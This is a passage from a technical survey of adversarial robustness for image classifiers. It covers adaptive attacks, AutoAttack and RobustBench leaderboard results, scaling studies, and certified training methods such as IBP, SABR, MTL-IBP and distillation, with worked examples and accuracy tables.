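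Athalye and colleagues recommend testing defences with adaptive attacks. The attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the stated perturbation set. If the designer later changes the defence, the attacker must adapt again. Athalye and colleagues also object to artificially limiting the attacker's computing time, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

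When a designer runs several attacks, an image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Two attacks that each leave 60% of images correctly classified may together leave only 20%, if they succeed on different images.

Adaptive testing is hard to do well on one's own defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the count does not show how often defences fail across the field. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks got past all twelve published language-model defences they tested.

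### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise and time and makes results hard to compare. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square, randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Square needs no gradient, so a flat region like the one in the example network does not stop it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard tool and says it has been tried on more than 50 models.

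The gap between a network's accuracy under plain PGD and under AutoAttack depends on the network. For adversarially trained networks, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) puts the gap at about one percentage point when PGD runs for 40 steps on a well-chosen loss. A network trained with a one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap of almost nine points.

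RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on published models. It generally excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop at test time, on the grounds that such defences often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. Its CIFAR-10 table for radius 8/255 includes four defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and accuracies under attack of 0% to 1.35%.

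AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it tests, so it can also overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a small convolutional module, placed in front of a classifier, that defeats gradient attacks even though it is fully differentiable. Square can still succeed against it, but randomly combining several such models defeats Square as well. The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences does not solve this problem, because it contains only gradient attacks.

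RobustBench therefore has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which it lowers when someone finds a stronger attack. MeanSparse, which gives an adversarially trained network an operator that removes small variations of the internal values around their mean, shows why this matters. It appeared to set a new record under AutoAttack. The attack adapted to MeanSparse combines AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with BPDA.

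| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, including the one on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, the modified network scores lower than the network it was meant to improve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still names the first of these networks as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, citing the uncorrected figure of 75.28%.

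### The best results on CIFAR-10

The highest attack accuracy remaining on the leaderboard after such corrections is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this result in first place. The table shows some of the steps that led to it, with figures from RobustBench. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the depth and the second is the width multiplier.

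| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

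CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so most of the data in the last three rows comes from generative models. Both the quality and the number of these images matter. The 2023 network had the same architecture as the 2021 one and was trained on half as many synthetic images, but they came from a better generator.

The record network has roughly 365 million weights, extrapolating from the 267 million and 316 million in the 70- and 82-layer versions. Training it took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Much of that went into the attacks, because a training iteration with ten PGD steps per image takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data used. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation as the 2023 network, reached 71.59%.

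### How far scale can go

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observed that the best models were often very large ones from industrial laboratories, and asked how much longer computing power could drive progress. Bartoldson and colleagues addressed the same question by training networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

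loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is what remains when both are unlimited. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. Even for perfect synthetic images, the fitted curve levels off at an attack accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run. This is a long extrapolation, and it assumes the training methods and architectures of 2024.

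To see where the remaining 10% might come from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. On average they got about 64% right. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they either no longer showed a recognisable object or clearly showed one from another class. Without these images, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49%.

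Three raters from the same team are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the raters. But the finding concerns the perturbation set itself, so it also applies to certificates. If a box of radius 8/255 contains a clear picture of a different animal, a network that keeps its decision over the whole box misclassifies that picture.

### Why adversarial training has lasted

Unlike these broken defences, adversarial training has held up well. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and RobustBench now lists 44.04% for a network from the same paper. Years of stronger attacks have therefore lowered the figure by less than two percentage points.

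The leaderboard shows the same pattern for later networks. On its CIFAR-10 table, a stronger attack has lowered the AutoAttack figure by more than 0.13 points for only five entries. Two of these use MeanSparse, one mixes the outputs of two networks, one adds a block that solves a differential equation, and one replaces the activation function. The corrections are at most 0.13 points for defences that consist only of adversarial training on a standard architecture. Many entries have never been tested with an attack designed for them, but such an attack also has less to exploit when the network has no added component.

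Adversarial training also scales to ImageNet. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues cited its difficulty on that dataset as a drawback, but Bunzel's survey of RobustBench covers 30 ImageNet models, which average 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under attack at radius 4/255.

The main drawback of adversarial training at test time is lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points lower at radius 8/255. Otherwise the trained network runs like any other. Adversarial training needs only gradients, not a relaxation derived for each new type of layer, so it puts few constraints on the architecture. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

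## Training networks that can be certified

Adversarial training produces networks that withstand strong attacks, but verifiers can prove very little about them. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture at radius 2/255. The adversarially trained network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The other network was produced by certified training, whose loss includes a computed bound on the worst case. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower, at 70.71%, but the same verifier certified 64.4% of the images.

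### Why other networks resist certification

A network trained in the ordinary way is usually not robust, so there is little to certify. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), an MNIST network trained this way classified 98.93% of clean test images correctly. A PGD attack at radius 0.1 cut this to 18.32%, and the paper's bound certified no images.

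Adversarial training removes most of the counterexamples that attacks can find, but it leaves many unstable neurons and loose bounds. Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and radii typical of certified training, compared with more than 95% in the normally trained network mentioned above. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described above, IBP intervals were about 1,000 times too wide. The adversarial loss doesn't correct either problem, because it depends only on the network's output at single points.

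### The certified loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. If m_i is the margin of the correct class over rival i, this loss is

loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_i))

It falls whenever any margin rises. Suppose a verifier has computed a number L_i that lies at or below m_i everywhere in the perturbation set. Replacing each margin by its lower bound can then only raise the loss, so

max of ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_i(x′))) over all x′ ≤ ln(1 + Σ e^(−L_i))

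The right-hand side is the certified loss. It remains an upper bound even if the highest-scoring rival differs between points of the set. Wong and Kolter proved the inequality for every loss that depends only on differences between scores and never falls when a rival's score rises.

A certified loss below ln 2 (about 0.693) certifies that image, because the sum of the exponentials is then less than 1, so every L_i must be positive.

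The example network has one rival class, so its loss at margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). At the unperturbed point (0, 0), the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. Within radius 1, the true worst-case margin is 0.5, and the loss there is 0.474. IBP gives a lower bound of −2.5 on the margin, and so a certified loss of 2.579.

Gradient descent can lower this loss by changing the weights to improve the bound. Suppose the output weights of the first two ReLUs change from −1 to −s. The IBP bound becomes 1.5 − 4s, and at s = 0.3 it is 0.3, which certifies the decision. But the same change raises the margin at (2, 0) from −0.5 to 2.3, so the network no longer predicts the rival class there. If the rival class is correct for (2, 0), the network now misclassifies a clean input.

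### Training on a linear relaxation

Wong and Kolter started from the triangle relaxation, whose linear program is too slow to solve for every image at every training step. They used its dual, a maximisation problem in which every permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so they could set the variables by a formula instead of optimising them. Their formula gives each unstable ReLU's lower line the slope u/(u − l), the same as its upper line.

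With these slopes, computing the bound takes one backward pass through a network much like the one that computes gradients. Standard software can differentiate the bound, so training can proceed as usual. On the example network, the bound is −1, the same as the zonotope bound, and the certified loss is 1.313.

The MNIST network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 98.20% and a certified accuracy of 94.18% at radius 0.1. The typical radius that the method could certify around a correctly classified image rose from about 0.007 with ordinary training to 0.1.

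Bounding the hidden neurons made training slow because it required one pass per input dimension and another for each unstable neuron. Training this small network took about five hours on one GPU, which Wong and Kolter estimated was 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### Training on intervals

IBP takes much less computation, but its bounds on a randomly initialised network are so loose that training on them directly often diverges. Gowal and colleagues made it work with the loss

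κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss)

and two schedules. The radius ε starts at 0, where the two losses are equal, and rises slowly to its target. Meanwhile κ falls from 1 to ½, so the network first learns to classify and then to keep its bounds tight. On the example network, the combined loss at the end of both schedules is 1.390. They also found that training at a larger radius than the one used for testing can produce networks that generalise better.

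This raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%. Because IBP needs little computation, Gowal and colleagues could also train on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. Certified accuracy there was only 6.13% at radius 1/255, but guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

CROWN-IBP, the faster variant of CROWN described earlier, can supply a tighter bound while the intervals are at their loosest. The training method of the same name uses the weighted average

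(1 − β) · (IBP bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound)

The average of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so cross-entropy computed on it is still a certified loss. In most of the experiments in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, β falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so training ends on plain IBP. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, keeping β at 1 worked better and certified 53.97% of images, compared with 44.12% for IBP. On the example network, the CROWN-IBP bound is −0.5 and its loss is 0.974. With β = 0.5, the averaged bound is −1.5 and the loss is 1.701.

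In 2021 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues tightened the loose initial bounds by changing the initial weights. In a layer with 500 inputs and random weights of standard deviation √(2/500), a common choice, the affine step multiplies the average IBP radius by about 25. A ReLU then halves any interval centred on zero, so the radius grows about 12-fold per layer. Shi and colleagues chose smaller initial weights that keep the radius roughly constant across layers. They also added regularisation for the early phase of training and normalised the layers' values, which allowed much shorter schedules for ε.

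Smaller weights shrink both the true output range and the IBP interval. Mao and colleagues point out that tightness, the ratio between the two, does not depend on the scale of the initial weights. The initialisation makes the loss manageable at the start, but training still has to make the network tighter.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training on IBP alone produces networks that are easy to certify but have low clean accuracy. More recent methods train with a less pessimistic loss, then certify the networks using branch and bound.

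SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies IBP to a small box around a point that an attack has found. PGD first searches the full perturbation set for this point. SABR then places a box of radius λε around it, moving the box's centre inwards if necessary to keep the box within the set. With λ = 1 the loss is the IBP loss, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches the adversarial loss.

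In the example, suppose the attack finds (1, 1) and λ is 0.25. The centre moves to (0.75, 0.75), and both inputs range over [0.5, 1]. The ReLU outputs then lie in [1, 2], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.5 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the loss is 0.974. SABR can shrink the intervals further by multiplying them by a constant below 1 before each activation, which Kaulen and colleagues call ReLU shrinking.

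TAPS, from Yuhao Mao and colleagues in the same year, splits the network instead. IBP carries the perturbation set through the first layers, and PGD then searches the resulting box for the point that gives the highest loss when passed through the remaining layers. The box is too large, which overstates the worst-case loss, but PGD may miss the worst point, which understates it, so the two errors partly offset. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box. On the example network TAPS gains nothing, because the error comes from enclosing the first layer's outputs in a box, and an attack on that box can reach −2.5.

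De Palma and colleagues showed that a simpler combination also works. Their MTL-IBP loss, published in 2024, is

(1 − α) · (adversarial loss) + α · (IBP loss)

With α = 0.1 and an attack at (1, 1), the MTL-IBP loss in the example is 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 2.579 = 0.685. CC-IBP, from the same paper, averages the margins before computing the loss. The averaged margin is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.598. Because cross-entropy is convex, the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss for the same α.

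They called a family of losses expressive if it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0, equals the certified loss at α = 1, and rises continuously in between. SABR qualifies too, with the size of its box as α. They found that being able to adjust the trade-off was crucial for good results.

The best weight on the IBP loss can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, using a related loss. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the bounds had too little influence.

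### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks classify more images correctly than certifiable ones, and two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of this accuracy to certifiable networks. Both use knowledge distillation, in which a student network is trained to match the outputs or internal values of a teacher network. Here the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

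CC-Dist, from De Palma, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that compares the student network's features with the teacher's. Features are the values just before the last affine layer. For each feature, CC-Dist mixes the student's value on the attacked image with each end of its IBP interval, using the same α as the loss. The penalty is the larger of the squared distances from the teacher's value to the two mixed ends. Suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's is 1.2 under attack, and the IBP interval is [0, 3]. With α = 0.1, the mixed ends are 1.08 and 1.38, so the penalty is 0.38², or about 0.14. Using the full interval would give a penalty of 4.

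On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 it improved clean accuracy by about one percentage point but left certified accuracy almost unchanged. Adversarially trained teachers gave better results than teachers with ordinary training.

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues presented in June 2026, applies distillation only to the adversarial part of the loss:

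(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · (IBP loss)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean one. It has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, increasing the margin always lowers the adversarial loss. But if the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the loss is lowest when the margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this may make the loss smoother.

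Melis and colleagues trained both methods with the same teacher and software at radius 2/255. AD-CERT certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images and CC-Dist 59.80%, but CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy, 81.04% against 79.21%. CC-Dist had certified 64.43% in De Palma's own experiments, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap. At 8/255, both methods certify fewer images than SortNet, whose architecture limits how quickly its output can change.

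### Training losses that are not upper bounds

Many of these losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. The table compares them on the example network at radius 1, where the true worst-case loss is 0.474.

| Training loss | Margin used | Loss | Always an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, attack at (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.474 | No |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.598 | No |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.5 and −2.5 | 0.685 | No |
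| SABR, λ = 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.974 | No |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | −0.5 | 0.974 | Yes |
| Wong and Kolter | −1 | 1.313 | Yes |
| IBP, κ = 0 | −2.5 | 2.579 | Yes |

Every loss in the table is at least the true worst-case loss of 0.474, but only because the attack found the worst point. If PGD gets stuck at (−0.5, 0), where the margin is 1.5, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.439. The SABR loss is 0.201, because the SABR box around that point contains only inputs with a margin of 1.5. Both are below the true worst case. The losses used by TAPS and the two distillation methods are also not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. Neither is the loss of Gowal and colleagues when κ is above 0, because it includes the clean loss.

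None of this affects the validity of a certificate computed after training, because the verifier computes its own bounds from the finished weights over the full perturbation set, without using the training loss. Training with a loss that underestimates the worst case may reduce the number of images that can be certified, but a sound verifier will still never certify an image that is not robust.

### The puzzle of loose bounds

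*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that training with tighter relaxations usually produced worse networks, although one would expect a more accurate certified loss to produce better ones. The study compared five relaxations, using the same one to train and certify each network. The table's tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, measured on one ordinary MNIST network, and a higher score means a tighter relaxation. The percentages are certified accuracies after training, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

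| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

hBox handles affine layers exactly but encloses each unstable ReLU in an interval, as IBP does. It is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. With a perfect optimiser it could therefore never do worse, since the best weights for IBP would be certified at least as well by hBox. It did do worse, so Jovanović and colleagues looked for the cause in the optimisation.

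"On the Paradox of Certified Training" identified two properties of relaxations that can mislead gradient descent. A relaxation is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make its bound jump. It is sensitive if its bound is a complicated function of the weights, with many places where gradient descent can get stuck.

Both appear in the example network if the third neuron becomes ReLU(x1 + w), where w is a trainable constant close to 0. At radius 1, the lower bounds on the margin are:

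| Relaxation | Bound for w < 0 | Bound for w ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Zonotope | −1.5 + (1 + w)²/2 | −1.5 + (1 + w)²/2 |
| CROWN | −1.5 | −0.5 + w |

CROWN's bound jumps by one unit at w = 0, where its rule switches the slope from 0 to 1. Just below zero the bound is flat, so its gradient is zero even though a slightly larger w would give a much better bound. The zonotope's bound has no jump, but it is already quadratic in w after one hidden layer.

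Jovanović and colleagues measured sensitivity by the degree of the polynomials needed to express the output bounds after a shift in the first layer's weights. The degree is 1 for IBP at any depth, but it grows rapidly for CROWN and zonotopes because they divide by u − l at each unstable neuron. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, their formula gives a degree of up to 60,000 in the worst case.

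The five relaxations differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate which difference matters. A more direct experiment deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version widened the interval by a constant amount, and the others by an amount that jumped as the interval's ends moved. The versions with jumps were all about equally tight, and tighter than the constant one. With a maximum widening of 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0% for the constant version, 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many. A few jumps therefore did less harm than the constant version's extra looseness, but many jumps did much more.

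Removing the bad properties from existing relaxations was difficult. If CROWN always uses slope 1, the jump at w = 0 disappears, but another appears where a neuron becomes completely inactive. Using the same line for inactive neurons removes that jump too, but makes the relaxation much looser. None of the modified relaxations that Jovanović and colleagues tried outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

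If jumps and sensitivity are what hold back tight relaxations, removing them from the loss should let those relaxations overtake IBP. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random changes to them:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of loss(θ + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

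They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps and can be differentiated any number of times, provided the original does not grow too fast. In the example, with σ = 0.1, the average of CROWN's bound at w = −0.05 is about −1.17 and its slope is about 3.8, and gradient ascent on it now moves w across zero. On a small convolutional network, σ = 10^−6 left a bad local minimum in place, 5 × 10^−5 removed it, and 5 × 10^−4 made the loss almost flat.

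The first experiments used PGPE, which needs no gradients. It adds and subtracts random changes to the weights, compares the losses, and moves the weights in the directions that reduced the loss. Balauca and colleagues used 256 samples per step and started from an adversarially trained network. They certified all the networks with the same complete verifier, so the results do not depend on which relaxation suits each network. The table shows certified accuracy for a small convolutional network. DeepPoly is equivalent to CROWN here.

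| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP performs best in every comparison that uses ordinary gradients, and DeepPoly in every one that uses PGPE. This reversal supports the explanation of Jovanović and colleagues, but less strongly at the larger radii, where DeepPoly's lead with PGPE is less than half a point and ordinary IBP training remains best. CROWN-IBP also stayed behind IBP at those radii, even with smoothing. PGPE is a poor optimiser because 256 samples explore only 128 directions among all the weights, and it lowered IBP's results by three to five points.

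A faster method, randomised gradient smoothing, averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. Unlike PGPE, it does not provably follow the smoothed loss where the original loss jumps. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, above the 53.81% of MTL-IBP. IBP reached only 45.36% on the same network, so most of DeepPoly's lead over IBP did not come from smoothing. Looser bounds therefore do not always train better networks.

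Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may also contribute to the puzzle. They could not test their method on the seven-layer network that leading methods use, because DeepPoly takes too much computation. That network has about 14 times as many weights as the largest one they trained on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP certified 63.24% on it, compared with 59.34% for their best result.

### How interval training changes a network

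The weights of an IBP-trained network adapt to interval bounds, as the earlier comparison with CROWN showed. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports an extreme case, in which an IBP-trained MNIST network had a certified accuracy at radius 0.3 of 89.32% with IBP bounds, but only 34.74% with CROWN and 2.23% with the relaxation of Wong and Kolter.

Mao and colleagues studied this adaptation by measuring tightness. They proved that in deep linear networks, under certain conditions on the weights, a small step that reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation does not reduce tightness. They then compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT, a forerunner of TAPS, attacks enclosures of hidden values without using IBP, and IBP-R adds a mild IBP-based penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier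 papers.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | Not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
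| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. High tightness restricts the signs of the weights. At 2/255 the harm from this restriction outweighs the benefit of tighter intervals, and the network with the best certified accuracy still has IBP intervals about 30 times too wide. A complete verifier can close the gap between these intervals and the exact bounds. At 8/255 the networks with nearly exact intervals have the highest certified accuracy.

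SABR's results depend on the same balance. SABR passes a box of size λε through the network, where ε is the perturbation radius. When Mao and colleagues reduced λ at a radius of 2/255 on a seven-layer network, tightness fell, and both clean and certified accuracy improved until λ reached about 0.4. Across different radii, tightness depended mainly on λε and much less on ε.

Depth loosens the bounds at initialisation faster than width does, so training has to restrict a deep network more than a wide one. When networks of 3 to 13 layers were trained with IBP on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening the seven-layer network kept raising this accuracy, with diminishing gains, up to 16 times the standard width.

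## What certified training costs

Networks that a verifier can certify make many more mistakes on ordinary images than other networks do. They are also small by current standards, and checking their certificates can take longer than training them.

### Clean and certified accuracy

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the best published results of earlier methods. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. All the methods except SortNet train the same seven-layer ReLU network.

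| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
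| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

(The 65.20% given earlier for AD-CERT comes from a separate comparison in the same paper.)

At the two smaller radii, the newer AD-CERT improves on IBP's certified accuracy by about nine points on CIFAR-10 and eight on TinyImageNet, and on its clean accuracy by even more. At 8/255, certified accuracy improves by only 0.56 points, and every method in the table misclassifies at least 44% of the unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

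SortNet certifies 4.55 points more than AD-CERT at 8/255 but falls eight to ten points behind it in the other two columns. Its certificates come from its architecture, so it doesn't depend on the interval bounds that the other methods train on.

Certified training reduces accuracy much less on easy data. On MNIST at radius 0.3, AD-CERT has 98.85% clean accuracy and 93.98% certified accuracy.

### A teacher and its student

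The student network in AD-CERT has the same architecture as its teacher, so comparing the two shows what is lost in exchange for the certificates. Attack accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher: clean | Teacher: attack | Student: clean | Student: attack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
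| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues estimate that every teacher's certified accuracy is about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to establish that figure. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still certify none of ten random images about 6% of the time. A value near zero is still plausible, since De Palma's verifier certified only 1.2% of 500 images on a similar network at 2/255.

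A failed verification doesn't show that a network lacks robustness, so the teacher's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from about zero to 41.99%. The student's is between 35.84% and 36.69%, which falls inside the teacher's range, so these figures don't determine which network is more robust. The student's clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower than the teacher's, but its robust accuracy is known to within one point.

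The teacher's accuracy under attack is probably not far above its true robust accuracy, because such figures have held up well for plain adversarial training. But this is a judgement from experience, and exact search has left much wider gaps unresolved even on small MNIST networks.

For MNIST at radius 0.3, the student is provably more robust than the teacher on this test set, by at least 15 images out of 10,000, because its certified accuracy (93.98%) exceeds the teacher's attack accuracy (93.83%). In the other four rows, the student does worse under attack, by 0.4 to 5.3 points. Someone who only needs a network to withstand known attacks would have little reason to choose the student on CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet.

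### How much the methods have improved

Comparing methods by a single pair of accuracies for each can mislead, because every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A researcher can make a new method look better by choosing a favourable trade-off or by tuning the method more carefully than its rivals. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results that none of its other results beats on one accuracy without being worse on the other.

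IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP each got 300 training runs per benchmark, with an optimiser choosing the settings. Running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too long, so the search used quick bounds from IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. α,β-CROWN then verified networks from the resulting fronts. The table shows one retuned network per method and benchmark, again with clean accuracy first.

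| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Most of the older results were undertuned. The best earlier certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 was 57.11%, with a clean accuracy of 67.60%. Retuning raised certified accuracy by almost four points and clean accuracy by almost nine. On TinyImageNet, SABR gained more than six points of certified accuracy and more than 11 of clean accuracy. The older results were weaker partly because later work had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the certified loss, which proved important in the search for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. Plain IBP also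 did better with more weight on the clean loss than researchers usually give it.

These results change the ranking in the first table too. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of images, about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, at nearly the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT might also improve with 300 training runs, because Melis and colleagues tuned it only lightly. On MNIST at radius 0.3, retuned IBP certifies 94.00%, about the same as AD-CERT's 93.98%.

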